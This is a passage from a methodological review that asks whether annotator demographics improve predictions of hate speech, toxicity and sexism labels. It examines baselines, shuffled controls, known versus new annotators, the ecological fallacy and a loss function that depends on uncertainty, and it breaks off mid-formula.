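AWAN's macro F1 against the majority label was 0.83, compared with 0.80 for a text-only model trained on majority labels. These are averages over five runs that varied by about 0.01, so random initialisation is unlikely to explain the gain. A variant that reserved a place for each of the 48 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity reached 0.81.

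For individual labels, the baseline was instead a multi-task model with a shared encoder and six output layers, one for each of a tweet's six labels. It took no demographic inputs and scored 0.75, while AWAN scored 0.74 and the 48-combination variant 0.75. Adding demographics therefore did not improve the prediction of individual labels, where an annotator's profile should matter most.

Tahaei and Bergler draw much the same conclusion, suggesting that the improvement comes from training on several labels per tweet "rather than the demographics alone". Their explanation makes sense, since six individual labels contain more information than one majority label. Majority labels don't distinguish a 6–0 vote from a 4–2 vote, but a model trained on individual labels can learn that the 4–2 tweet is a borderline case. It can also learn from the 856 tied tweets, which couldn't be used to train the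 text-only model.

The paper does not report the multi-task model's score on majority labels, which would help show whether demographics contributed to the gain. If the model also reached 0.83 on those labels, demographics would have contributed nothing.

The comparison on individual labels may also be flawed. If the dataset always lists the six annotators in the same order of gender and age, each of the six output layers would correspond to one demographic group. The baseline would then have included information about gender and age, though not ethnicity.

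AWAN's gains over the text-only model varied with how far annotators agreed. In this table, the text-only score comes first in each cell.

| Annotators' votes | Tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 366 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.88 → 0.91 |
| 5–1 | 260 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| 4–2 | 308 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.65 |

F1 rose most on the most disputed tweets, and Tahaei and Bergler take this as a sign that demographic attention helps in ambiguous cases. But F1 also rose by 0.03 on the unanimous tweets, where all six annotators gave the same answer and their profiles could not help a model predict it.

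A simpler explanation for all three rows is that the model labels tweets as sexist more readily, since precision fell and recall rose each time. Lowering the text-only model's threshold would have a similar effect, and would probably change F1 most among the 4–2 tweets, where that model missed half of the sexist ones. Comparing the models at thresholds tuned for each would show whether this explanation is right.

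The gain was also larger in Spanish (0.05) than in English (0.03), and the same was true with a multilingual encoder. The text-only models performed worse in Spanish, so they had more room to improve.

Both models could also avoid many of their mistakes on individual labels by interpreting the text better, without any information about the annotators. They score about 0.75, whereas a model that perfectly predicted each tweet's majority label would match 84% of the individual labels on these 934 tweets.

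Even so, demographics might help to predict a group's average judgement. Wang and colleagues asked language models to estimate the average offensiveness rating of a text, with and without an annotator's profile. The profiles improved the estimates, most clearly after the researchers averaged the estimates made for the different annotators of the same text. Averaging may explain some of the improvement, since the errors of several slightly different estimates partly cancel out, but it cannot explain all of it, because the estimates also improved before averaging.

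### A text-only baseline at chance level

Zhang and Çöltekin report by far the largest gain. They predicted individual labels on two datasets, Measuring Hate Speech and the toxicity data by Kumar and colleagues. On hate speech, their contrastive model reached an F1 of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a text-only model. On toxicity, the contrastive model reached 0.645 and the text-only model 0.486.

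The text-only model trained on majority labels, while the contrastive model trained on individual ones. The test used individual labels, which put the text-only model at a disadvantage, but this mismatch cannot explain a score as low as 0.415.

On both the hate speech and toxicity datasets, the text-only model did little better than random guessing. In the hate speech test data, 42.6% of the labels are "hate speech", so a program that always gave that label would have a precision of 0.426, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.60. The text-only model's precision was only slightly higher, at 0.438. In the toxicity test data, 44.7% of the labels are "toxic", and the model's precision was 0.453.

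These scores come from Sentence-BERT, an encoder designed to produce one vector for a whole sentence. Zhang and Çöltekin chose it for their main results because it performed best overall. In an appendix, they repeat the comparison with two other encoders. The text-only model works with those, although it still trains on majority labels.

| Encoder | Task | Text only | One-hot profile | Contrastive model |
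|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | hate speech | 0.415 | 0.687 | 0.725 |
| BERT | hate speech | 0.698 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| RoBERTa | hate speech | 0.702 | 0.668 | 0.710 |
| Sentence-BERT | toxicity | 0.486 | 0.616 | 0.645 |
| BERT | toxicity | 0.593 | 0.601 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | toxicity | 0.613 | 0.621 | 0.645 |

With BERT and RoBERTa, the gain on hate speech shrank from 0.31 to about 0.01, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.02 to 0.03). Adding the profile as a one-hot vector made the hate speech scores worse.

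On toxicity, a gain of 0.03 to 0.04 remains. With six runs per model, it is too large to be explained by random initialisation. Encoding the annotator's profile as a one-hot vector gives only about 0.01 of the gain, and the rest comes with the contrastive model. The size of the gain is hard to judge because always answering "toxic" would give an F1 of 0.62, higher than either text-only score in the appendix. A measure that does not reward answering "toxic" often, such as AUC, would be more informative.

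The remaining gain may also come from the model recognising individual annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin split the data by text, not by annotator. In their hate speech dataset, 2,315 of the 2,316 annotators are in the training data. In the toxicity dataset, about two-thirds of the test annotators also appear in the training data.

Annotators' demographic profiles can also identify individual annotators. The toxicity dataset already had few annotators per demographic combination, and filtering left only 4,408 of the 17,280 annotators, so many profiles probably belong to one or two people. The contrastive loss strengthens this effect because it adjusts each profile's representation to fit the labels of the people who share it.

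Zhang and Çöltekin report neither a shuffled control nor a model that replaces the profile with an annotator ID. Their closest equivalent is a model with one layer per annotator, but it had too few labels to train each layer well. A model that shares most of its parameters across annotators and learns only a short vector for each would be a fairer test of how much the ID alone can help.

The missing control matters especially because Orlikowski and colleagues used the same toxicity dataset in 2023 and found that modelling demographic groups gave no gain over either a text-only model or randomly shuffled groups. Zhang and Çöltekin attribute the difference to their own richer combinations of attributes. They may be right, but such combinations also identify annotators more precisely.

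They also tried to measure which attributes matter most. For each annotator, they took the 50 others with the most similar learned representations and counted how many shared a given attribute. On hate speech, neighbours had the same level of education 2.59 times as often as expected by chance, the same political ideology 2.57 times as often, and the same race only 1.21 times as often.

This ranking is an unreliable guide to the importance of race. The model computes each annotator's representation from their profile, so people with similar profiles would tend to be neighbours even if the model had learned nothing about labelling. The highest possible ratio also differs between attributes. Most of the pool is White, so two random annotators have the same race 68.5% of the time, and the ratio for race cannot exceed 1.46. Two random annotators match on education only 24.4% of the time, so the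 ratio for education could reach 4.1. An untrained projection of the same profiles would be a better baseline than chance.

### Changes to the loss function

DiADEM, the model that both joins and multiplies the profile and text vectors, also has a new loss function, which adds a penalty for errors in predicting how much an item's annotators disagree. It was tested on the DICES chatbot conversations and on VOICED, a dataset of political offence.

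*Learning Who Disagrees* reports a correlation of 0.75 between predicted and observed levels of disagreement on DICES, which means the predictions account for about 56% of the variation between conversations (0.75 squared). This is a strong result, but the loss trains the model to predict exactly this quantity. Disagreement can also be predictable from a conversation's wording, without any information about the annotators. Attributing the result to demographics would require a comparison with the same model, trained with the same loss but without demographic inputs.

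DiADEM's main neural competitor is DisCo, a model that predicts the distribution of labels for each item and each annotator. On VOICED, DiADEM has higher accuracy than DisCo (80.0% vs. 78.4%) but lower macro F1 (55.7 vs. 57.3), according to Wizwand's online benchmark table *Toxicity Classification on VOICED item-level (binary)*.

An accuracy of 80% means little on this dataset. A third model in the table has an accuracy of 77.9%, but its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale up to 100, is only 1.5, so it must be giving the more common answer almost every time. DiADEM is about two points more accurate than this model, but its macro F1 is lower than DisCo's, which suggests that it handles the rarer label less well.

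DiADEM does better than DisCo on soft labels. Wizwand lists its distance from the observed label distribution as 2.5, compared with 3.4 for DisCo. A model trained to predict how much annotators disagree should do well on this measure, whether or not it uses demographics.

The same research group had already added annotator metadata to DisCo. In *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025*, Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025) report consistent improvements on three datasets, which they credit to both the demographics and a loss that directly optimises the predicted distribution.

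DiADEM also learns a weight for each demographic attribute, and *Learning Who Disagrees* reports that race and age received the most weight on both datasets. However, each weight multiplies a learned vector, so halving the weight and doubling the vector leaves the predictions unchanged. Unless training fixes the size of the vectors, a large weight does not show that an attribute matters more. Retraining the model without race and comparing the scores would test the importance of race more directly.

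### Scoring only the targeted group

Gupta and colleagues trained all their models on individual annotations, which avoids one of the most common problems. In November 2026 they reported a macro F1 of 0.65 on Measuring Hate Speech for their model with separate layers for annotator groups and target groups. A model with layers for target groups alone scored 0.49. Another baseline, which adds the annotator's group to the input text as Fleisig and colleagues did, scored 0.55. They split the data by post and averaged the scores over five runs, and the differences between models are much larger than the variation between runs.

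They counted only predictions for annotators who belonged to the group that the post targets. They reasoned that members of a targeted group are often best placed to judge whether a post harms them. These cases make up 11,438 of the 50,729 pairs of annotator and target, or 23%. In about two-thirds of them, the shared group is White.

With this scoring, the target group already determines the annotator's group, so stating the annotator's group adds no information at test time and can make a difference only through training. Black annotators supplied fewer than 10% of the labels on posts about Black people, so a model that ignores annotator groups learns mainly how other annotators judge those posts. White annotators supplied 76% of the labels on posts about White people, so ignoring the annotator's group should do little harm there.

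The gains do not follow this pattern. Compared with the target-only model, recall rose from 0.40 to 0.57 when White annotators judged posts about White people, but only from 0.61 to 0.70 when Black annotators judged posts about Black people. The increases for Asian and Latino annotators were 0.21 and 0.19. If differences between groups were the main cause, White annotators should have had one of the smallest improvements. Other differences in the architecture probably contributed a good deal to the gains.

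The baseline that includes the annotator's group in the text has a separate problem. It trains its whole encoder, with 67 million adjustable weights, whereas the new model trains about 626,000 weights and leaves its encoder unchanged. Gupta and colleagues trained every model with the same optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001, but developers usually fine-tune encoders of this kind at 0.00005 or less. Training at no less than 20 times the usual rate can destroy much of what an encoder learned in pretraining, so the score of 0.55 may understate how well this method performs.

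The new model kept its advantage under more realistic conditions. Real posts are not labeled with the group they target, so Gupta and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect the target group, which was right 77% to 87% of the time depending on the group. When the classifier's predictions replaced human labels, the new model's macro F1 fell to 0.59, and the baselines fell to 0.49 and 0.45. On the toxicity data by Kumar and colleagues, a version trained on one combined label per annotator group scored 0.68, compared with 0.60 and 0.56 for the baselines.

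The experiments include neither a text-only model nor one with annotator IDs. They also lack a shuffled control, which would be easy to run with only four annotator groups.

### The gains side by side

In the table, "known annotators" are people whose labels also appear in the training data. The last column lists a comparison that would help isolate how much demographics contribute.

| Study | Reported gain | Label used for scoring | Split | Control needed |
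|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues, toxicity | error 1.05 → 0.62 | individual | new comments, known annotators | annotator vectors without demographics |
| Tahaei and Bergler, 2024, sexism | F1 0.78 → 0.83 | majority | new tweets, probably new annotators | same preprocessing and copies without profiles |
| Tahaei and Bergler, 2024, intention | macro F1 0.48 → 0.55 | majority | as above | as above, with repeated runs |
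| Tahaei and Bergler, 2025, sexism | macro F1 0.80 → 0.83 | majority | new tweets, probably new annotators | multi-task model scored on majority labels |
| Tahaei and Bergler, 2025, sexism | none (0.75 → 0.74–0.75) | individual | as above | shuffled profiles |
| Zhang and Çöltekin, hate speech | F1 0.415 → 0.725; about 0.01 with BERT or RoBERTa | individual | new texts, known annotators | text-only model trained on individual labels; annotator IDs; shuffled profiles |
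| Zhang and Çöltekin, toxicity | F1 0.486 → 0.645; 0.03–0.04 with BERT or RoBERTa | individual | new texts, about two-thirds known annotators | as above |
| *Learning Who Disagrees*, political offence | accuracy 78.4% → 80.0%; macro F1 57.3 → 55.7 | one label per item | — | same loss without demographics |
| Gupta and colleagues, hate speech | macro F1 0.49 or 0.55 → 0.65 | labels from the targeted group | new posts, same annotator pool | text-only model; shuffled groups |

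## Recognising known annotators versus predicting new ones

Gordon and colleagues, like Zhang and Çöltekin, mostly tested their models on people who had also labelled texts for the training data. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that has learned how Hispanic women label texts from one that has learned how three particular Hispanic women do. The difference matters in practice because a moderation system mostly has to predict the reactions of users who have never labelled anything for it.

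### The ecological fallacy

Members of a group can differ from one another far more than the group's average differs from other groups' averages. Suppose two groups of equal size label the same texts. Group A calls 55% of them toxic and group B 45%. A model that has no information about the text or the annotator is right 50% of the time at best. Given the annotator's group, it can predict "toxic" for everyone in A and "not toxic" for everyone in B, which raises its accuracy to 55%.

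Suppose that half of A's members call 90% of texts toxic and the other half 20%, while half of B's members call 80% toxic and the other half 10%. The group averages are still 55% and 45%. But a model given each annotator's ID can predict that person's usual answer, which is right 90% of the time for the strictest and most lenient people and 80% of the time for the rest, or 85% overall.

When the model is given only an annotator's group, it is least accurate for the lenient half of group A. It predicts "toxic" for these annotators, who give that answer 20% of the time, so it is wrong about them 80% of the time. Inferring that they are strict because their group is strict on average is the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson described in 1950.

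Even one earlier label predicts a person's answer better than their group does here. A model that repeats each person's previous answer is right 75% of the time. Adding the group as an input doesn't improve accuracy, because the previous answer is still the best guess in both groups.

In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues analysed, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same text. The maximum was 2.6% for POPQUORN and 1.7% for DICES. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

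The EXIST data show a similar pattern. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* fits a regression with a separate term for each tweet and each annotator. If an average man has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, the estimated chance is 51% for a woman who is otherwise like him. It is 91% for an annotator who is one standard deviation stricter than others with the same demographics.

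The paper also attributes 8% of the variance in labels to demographics, but this seems to be a mistake. The variances of the tweet, annotator and language terms add up to 39.6, and a logistic regression has a fixed residual variance of 3.3. That residual, which does not measure demographics, is 8% of the total.

### Adding groups to a model that knows the individual

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether adding an annotator's demographic group improves a model that already receives the annotator's ID as input. They sampled 5,002 annotators from the toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues, with 111,780 labels on 22,360 comments, and converted the five-point ratings to "toxic" or "non-toxic".

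Their baseline already modelled individual annotators. It ran each comment through RoBERTa and then through a layer trained only on one annotator's labels. The demographic model added a layer between the two, shared by everyone in the same group. A comment rated by a 30-year-old would pass through RoBERTa, the layer for ages 25 to 34 and then that person's own layer. The researchers built separate models for gender, age, education and sexual orientation, but did not test ethnicity.

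They also ran a shuffled control that kept the relative group sizes, because each group layer adds 590,592 weights, and the extra weights alone might improve the model. All the test annotators were already in the training data, but their layers had not been trained on the test comments.

The table gives macro F1 on a scale of 100 for some of the groups, with the standard deviation over three rounds of cross-validation.

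| Group | Annotators | No groups | True groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,116 | 68.0 ± 0.5 | 67.7 ± 0.5 | 67.6 ± 0.5 |
| Women | 2,450 | 62.2 ± 0.5 | 62.3 ± 1.2 | 62.4 ± 0.9 |
| Non-binary people | 23 | 56.3 ± 6.0 | 56.8 ± 7.2 | 58.0 ± 7.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1,861 | 66.7 ± 0.6 | 66.6 ± 0.8 | 66.9 ± 0.5 |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.3 ± 2.1 | 64.7 ± 2.2 | 62.8 ± 2.4 |
| Bachelor's degree | 1,879 | 66.2 ± 0.5 | 66.2 ± 0.8 | 66.8 ± 0.5 |

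Orlikowski and colleagues found no significant gain from the true groups over either alternative. In most groups, the model with shuffled groups had the highest average score. For the large groups, this is fairly strong evidence against a gain, since one of two or three points would have been noticeable. For the 23 non-binary annotators, the experiment could have missed a gain of five points.

The design also left group layers with only one way to help. The group layer and the individual's layer are both linear, and two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single one:

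u·(Gh) = (Gᵀu)·h

Here h is the text vector, G the group layer and u the annotator's own layer. The annotator's layer alone can express anything about an annotator that the two layers can express together. Group layers can therefore help only by letting the model use some members' labels to predict those of others in the group. The true groups helped no more than random sets of people did, even though this sharing should have been useful with only about 17 training labels per person.

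This result is compatible with the findings on jury learning. Gordon and colleagues' model did much better with both individual and group information than with group information alone. Orlikowski and colleagues added group information to a model that already had individual information, and it did not improve.

They do not conclude that demographics are useless. A group average can still serve as a first estimate when nothing else is known about an annotator. Testing this requires annotators who are not in the training data.

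### The same models on known and new annotators

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five combined datasets with 2,614 annotators and 147,297 labels. Annotators rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The offensiveness and politeness ratings come from POPQUORN and the safety ratings from DICES-350.

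The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual annotators' labels. Its input was either the text alone or the text preceded by a line about the annotator. That line contained the annotator's demographics (race, age, gender and education) in words, an ID number, or both. They trained every version 30 times with different random seeds and compared the average macro F1.

| Added to the text | Instance split (known annotators) | Annotator split (new annotators) |
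|---|---|---|
| Four attributes | small gain on all five tasks | negligible gain |
| ID | much larger gain | negligible gain |
| ID and attributes | about the same as ID alone | negligible gain |

An annotator ID cannot help a model predict a new annotator's labels, because that ID never appeared in the training data. Demographic attributes could have helped, since the training data included other women, other Black annotators and other people in their forties. They did not improve the predictions, which suggests that the model had learned little about how people in these groups generally label texts.

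On texts that annotators disagreed about, the model also predicted the distribution of ratings most accurately when it had annotator IDs. This again applies to known annotators.

The ID's success as plain text is a little surprising, because accuracy fell when Deng and colleagues appended IDs to the input of smaller encoders. The larger model may be better at connecting an arbitrary number with a person's habits, or the training set-up may explain the difference.

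To find out what the model had learned from the attributes, Orlikowski and colleagues divided the known annotators by how common their profiles were. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were White women in their fifties with a college degree, while only one was an Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. The largest gains came from annotators with unique profiles, and the gains for common profiles were neither consistent nor substantial. If the model had learned how demographics relate to labels, it should have done well on the profile shared by 17 annotators, for which it had about 590 training labels.

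If an annotator's demographic profile is unique, it works as an ID. The model can learn that the annotator listed as "Asian, 40 to 44 years old, a man, a graduate degree" rarely finds anything offensive, without learning anything about Asian men in general. When 17 people share a profile, the model can learn only how they label on average, which may not describe any of them well.

Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible explanation. People with rare profiles, such as older women with graduate degrees, may have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly. A shuffled control could distinguish between the two, but the 2025 experiments do not include one.

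The result for new annotators is also limited by small test sets, with 53 people for offensiveness and 25 for safety. The 30 seeds measure how much the scores vary with the randomness in training, but not how much they would vary with different test annotators. A real benefit for a small group could easily go unnoticed.

Small effects are hard to see in prediction error. If an attribute explains 2.6% of the variation in labels, a model that uses it perfectly reduces its typical error by only 1.3%. We would therefore expect a negligible gain whether the model has learned nothing about groups or has learned the little there is to learn.

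Even with an ID, models predict some known annotators less accurately than others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets without demographics. Every annotator had at least one label in the training data. The algorithms made larger errors for people who often disagreed with others, although models of individual annotators are supposed to represent these people better. More labels from a person did not significantly improve the predictions for that person.

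### How a profile identifies a person

Profiles become unique quickly as attributes accumulate. The table shows this for the 725 annotators in the EXIST training data.

| Recorded attributes | Possible profiles | Annotators per possible profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) and age (3) | 6 | 121 |
| plus ethnicity (8) | 48 | 15 |
| plus education (5) | 240 | 3 |
| plus country (45) | 10,800 | 0.07 |

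Annotators are spread unevenly across demographic profiles. Many possible profiles have no annotators and a few have dozens, so people outside the common profiles are easier to identify than the averages suggest. Only three of the 725 annotators are Middle Eastern, so their ethnicity narrows the choice to three people before the model uses gender or age.

Broader categories help, but they still leave many profiles with only one annotator. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* merges the 45 countries into five regions, which reduces the number of profiles that occur from 266 to 117. Removing the rare ones leaves 56 profiles with 649 annotators. The other 61 profiles therefore belong to 76 people, so at least 46 of them have one annotator each.

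Richer profiles might still help with new annotators, because they describe people in more detail. But an instance split also rewards the recognition of known annotators, so a higher score does not show which effect produced it. (Unique profiles also make it easier to re-identify annotators in published data.)

### Would richer profiles have changed the result?

According to Zhang and Çöltekin, the 2023 experiment showed no gain partly because it used one attribute at a time, and partly because it gave each annotator a separate output layer, which is hard to train on so few labels.

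Both criticisms are reasonable. Orlikowski and colleagues had themselves written that single attributes might be too coarse, since being a man may mean different things depending on his education. With about 17 training labels per person, the individual layers were probably poorly trained. Because every prediction passed through one of them, they could have obscured a benefit from the group layers.

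The 2025 experiments avoid both problems by giving the model four attributes together and using one output layer for all annotators. The attributes helped with known annotators, as Zhang and Çöltekin would predict, but the gain almost disappeared with new ones. Among known annotators, the gain was concentrated in those with unique profiles. Recognition of individual annotators explains these results much better than a hidden effect of combined demographics does.

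It does not fully settle the question, because the annotator profiles differ. Zhang and Çöltekin included political ideology in both of their datasets and the importance of religion in the toxicity data. Neither was available in the 2025 experiments. Attitudes to religion or politics may well generalise to new annotators better than age does.

The existing test cannot show whether richer profiles help predict the labels of new annotators, because it uses mostly known ones. But 891 of the 2,656 test annotators in the toxicity data do not appear in training. Scoring the existing predictions separately for these 891 people would test the claim without training another model. If the predictions were still better than those of a text-only model trained on individual labels, that would be real support for richer profiles.

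Orlikowski and colleagues counted ratings of 2 or more as toxic and report that 70% of labels are toxic. Zhang and Çöltekin counted ratings of 1 or more, which should produce more toxic labels, but report only 43%. Differences between the two samples probably don't explain this gap, so one of the papers may have swapped the classes. A swap would not affect macro F1, which the 2023 experiment used, but it would change Zhang and Çöltekin's F1, which measures performance on the toxic class only.

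Annotator IDs are not always a better input than demographics. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while IDs gave worse predictions than the text alone. It is unclear why this result differs from others, but the datasets or the architectures may explain it.

Xu and colleagues say their test of a model with many small expert networks measures how well it handles "unfamiliar annotators". But in four of their five datasets, 85% to 92% of annotators appear in both the training and test sets. In the fifth, the toxicity dataset, the overlap is 40%, and there the model beat its competitors in every demographic group.

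That could mean that its demographic inputs help with new annotators, or that the competing models predict poorly for annotators whose individual vectors have not been trained. Separate scores for known and new annotators would help decide between these explanations, as would testing the model without demographics.

Tahaei and Bergler's 2025 experiment on sexism, described earlier, probably used new annotators and also found no gain on individual labels. The clearest evidence on new annotators therefore shows no gain, but it comes from only a few studies.

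### Predictions for people who do not exist

Developers can use a model that has learned general patterns to make predictions about people who never took part in the annotation. *Everyone's Voice Matters* does this on a large scale. Its model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, predicts how much a text's annotators disagree, measured as the share who did not choose the majority label, so two dissenters out of five give a score of 0.4.

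The researchers used two datasets with demographic information. In one, annotators judged the offensiveness of social media posts. In the other, they estimated how many people would agree with everyday moral rules. The model received either the profiles of all of a text's annotators or one profile at a time. The table shows the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Input | Offensive posts | Moral rules |
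|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.086 | 0.056 |
| Text and all annotators' profiles | 0.086–0.087 | 0.065–0.073 |
| Text and one annotator's profile | 0.033 | 0.009 |

These results make it doubtful that the model learned much from the demographics. The profiles of all annotators contain more information about a panel than one member's profile, but only single profiles reduced the error. In the single-profile format, each text appears once for every annotator, always with the same disagreement score.

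The researchers acknowledge that this amounts to oversampling. If copies of the same text ended up in both the training and test data, the model could have memorised the answers, which would also explain an error as low as 0.009.

They next combined four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges into 140 invented profiles. For 600 texts from each dataset, the model predicted the level of disagreement once with each profile as input. The researchers took large variation in a text's predictions as a sign that the disagreement depended on who the annotators were, and attributed the disagreement to the text if the predictions hardly varied.

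One example is the rule "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family." The real annotators had a disagreement score of 0.5, but the average prediction across the invented profiles was 0.04. The researchers suggest that other annotators would have agreed more. That may be true, since few people object to family holidays, but no one asked other annotators to label the rule. A text-only model might well make the same prediction.

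Variation between the 140 predictions shows how sensitive the model is to the words in the profile, not how much people with those profiles differ. If the model was trained on very few Native Hawaiian annotators, the phrase "Native Hawaiian" may have no effect on its predictions, even if Native Hawaiian people would react differently. The phrase may also change the predictions arbitrarily, even where people's reactions would be the same.

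The model predicts the disagreement of a whole panel from the profile of one person, so it is unclear exactly what its predictions refer to. A score of 0.3 for a young Asian man could describe a panel that includes one such man or a panel made up entirely of such men. To validate such predictions, researchers would first have to choose one of the two meanings, then recruit a matching panel and compare its answers with the prediction.

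To test whether demographic profiles help a model predict new annotators' labels, researchers would need several people for each profile, with both the people and the texts new to the model. The model would also have to beat a text-only baseline and a version with shuffled profiles. Otherwise, accurate predictions might come from the text alone.

Recruiting five people for each of the 140 profiles would mean 700 people labelling 600 texts each. That is 420,000 labels for one dataset, about seven times as many as in all of EXIST. Even then, if people with a given profile are evenly divided on a text, the share of "yes" answers from a sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

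Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, demonstrate a more feasible check. They ask language models to rate a text as a member of a certain group would, then compare the distribution of predicted ratings with that of ratings from real members. Comparing averages would not be enough. In one of their examples, men and women give a comment the same average rating, but the four men all rate it near the middle of the scale, while the four women's ratings range from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive".

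The example also shows how little data there is to check against, with only four people in each group. Occhipinti and colleagues removed categories with too few annotators, which left two genders and three races. They describe people by at most two attributes at a time because more specific profiles would leave too few annotators to compare with. These datasets therefore can't be used to verify profiles with three attributes, like those in *Everyone's Voice Matters*.

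### Countries and small groups outside the data

All the annotators in both sets of experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues were from the United States, so the experiments provide no evidence about the effect of nationality. They also leave open whether the results for age, gender or race would hold in other countries. In the 2025 data, "Hispanic/Latino" describes people recruited in the United States, so the data provide no evidence about people in Chile or Spain for a model to learn from.

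National differences could be larger than differences between groups within one country. Orlikowski and colleagues note that people in different countries are known to judge harmful online content differently. Nationality might help predict the labels of new annotators even though age and gender do not.

To test this, researchers could leave out all annotators from one country during training and then predict their labels. This is stricter than an ordinary annotator split, in which other people from the same country usually remain in the training data. EXIST has annotators from 45 countries, but only about 16 per country on average. A dataset with a few countries and several hundred annotators in each would be more useful.

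Small groups within a country raise a similar problem, even when the model has seen some of their members. Zhang and Çöltekin's test data contain 64 hate speech labels and 86 toxicity labels from non-binary annotators. On those 64 labels, a model with one-hot profiles had an F1 of 0.596, and one that ran the profiles through a text encoder had 0.744. On the 6,018 labels from women, the same two models scored 0.698 and 0.706. With so few labels, the large gap for non-binary annotators is probably mostly chance.

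If a model predicts 70% of 64 labels correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. For 6,018 labels, it is about one point. Both margins are too small because the calculation treats every label as independent. Test annotators in the hate speech data contributed fewer than five labels each on average, so the 64 labels probably come from around 14 people, and a few unusual individuals could change the result.

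Zhang and Çöltekin caution against reading much into their scores for minority groups, because the texts that non-binary annotators received may have been unusually easy or difficult. To make comparisons between groups fairer, they recommend that all annotators label a shared set of texts that includes disputed cases.

Even with a shared set of texts, studies would need more people. If members of two groups differ from one another as much as those in groups A and B above, a study would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups' averages. Having each person label more texts would not lower that number. For all but the biggest groups, only the largest datasets discussed here have close to that many people.

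## When demographic inputs help and when they hurt

Even within one dataset, how much demographic inputs help can vary with which texts and annotators are in the training and test sets. Cai and Zafarani split the Measuring Hate Speech data in 1,400 different ways to find out what the cases where these inputs help have in common.

For each split, the study trained a small classifier with and without the annotators' demographics and compared the AUC, averaged over five runs. The comments and annotators in the test sets did not appear in the training data, so the classifier could not benefit from recognising individual annotators.

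Annotators in this dataset labeled comments as hateful, not hateful or unclear. Cai and Zafarani scored disagreement on each comment from 0, when everyone gave the same answer, to 1, when answers were split evenly among the three labels. They also repeated the experiment without the "unclear" labels.

### What the favourable splits had in common

Demographics tended to help more when annotators agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments. Gains were also larger when there was more training data and when the demographic profiles in the test set had appeared in training. The table shows how strongly each property correlated with the gain in AUC.

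| Property of the split | Three labels | Without "unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean disagreement in training | −0.315 | −0.885 |
| Mean disagreement in testing | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Share of "unclear" labels in testing | 0.258 | — |
| Number of training comments | 0.244 | 0.702 |
| Number of training labels | 0.201 | 0.526 |
| Number of test profiles seen in training | 0.156 | 0.081 |

With three labels, these correlations are all fairly weak. Test disagreement accounts for about 7% of the variation in gains (0.259 squared), and profile overlap for about 2%. A regression on training disagreement, test disagreement, training labels and profile overlap explains 19%. Most of the correlations are statistically significant, but with 1,400 splits even a correlation of 0.06 would be.

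Test disagreement no longer matters once the "unclear" labels are removed. If two annotators call a comment hateful and a third calls it unclear, dropping the third answer makes the annotators look unanimous. Removing these labels cut the median disagreement to 7.7% of its previous level. Cai and Zafarani conclude that finer labels preserve the borderline judgments that demographics might help to explain.

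The correlation with training disagreement became much stronger (−0.885). The correlation with the number of training comments (0.702) is less reliable, because the rank correlation, which extreme splits affect less, is only 0.206.

Cai and Zafarani suggest that demographics can help more on test comments that annotators disagree about, and that patterns are easier to learn from training comments that annotators agree on. The second explanation is less obvious, because comments that everyone labels the same way contain no examples of groups disagreeing.

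The number of labels per comment may explain part of the pattern, because a comment with only one label cannot show disagreement. In the split that Cai and Zafarani used for their later experiments, training comments averaged 2.6 labels and had a mean disagreement of 0.27, while test comments averaged 1.2 labels and had a mean disagreement of 0.17.

Cai and Zafarani describe their results as descriptive, not causal. The properties partly vary together, and all the splits reuse the same comments. The results do not justify deleting disputed texts from the training data, because these texts may contain most of the evidence about group differences. A deployed system also cannot use disagreement to decide when to rely on demographics, because disagreement about a text is unknown until people have labelled it.

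In one of the splits, disagreement averaged 0.21 in training and 0.75 in testing. Adding demographics raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0 (on a scale of 100), while shuffled profiles lowered it to 64.5. This is some evidence that demographics can help with new annotators when the texts are highly disputed, although Cai and Zafarani picked this split to illustrate a favourable case. In another split, both averages were about 0.25 and demographics made no difference.

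The gain also depended on the model. The classifier above used a fixed text encoder. On the same favourable split, BERTweet, a fine-tuned encoder, scored 78.0 without demographics and 78.2 with them. Switching encoders helped about ten times as much as adding demographics to the weaker model. Cai and Zafarani attribute the smaller gain to feeding BERTweet the demographics as special tokens, but BERTweet also had less room to improve.

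### A correction that depends on uncertainty

Cai and Zafarani then built a model that relies on demographics mainly when the text leaves the label uncertain. It predicts a label from the text alone and then adds a demographic correction. A gate controls the size of the correction.

The text-only classifier produces a logit for each label, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities p. The model measures its uncertainty as the normalised entropy of the probabilities:

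u = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

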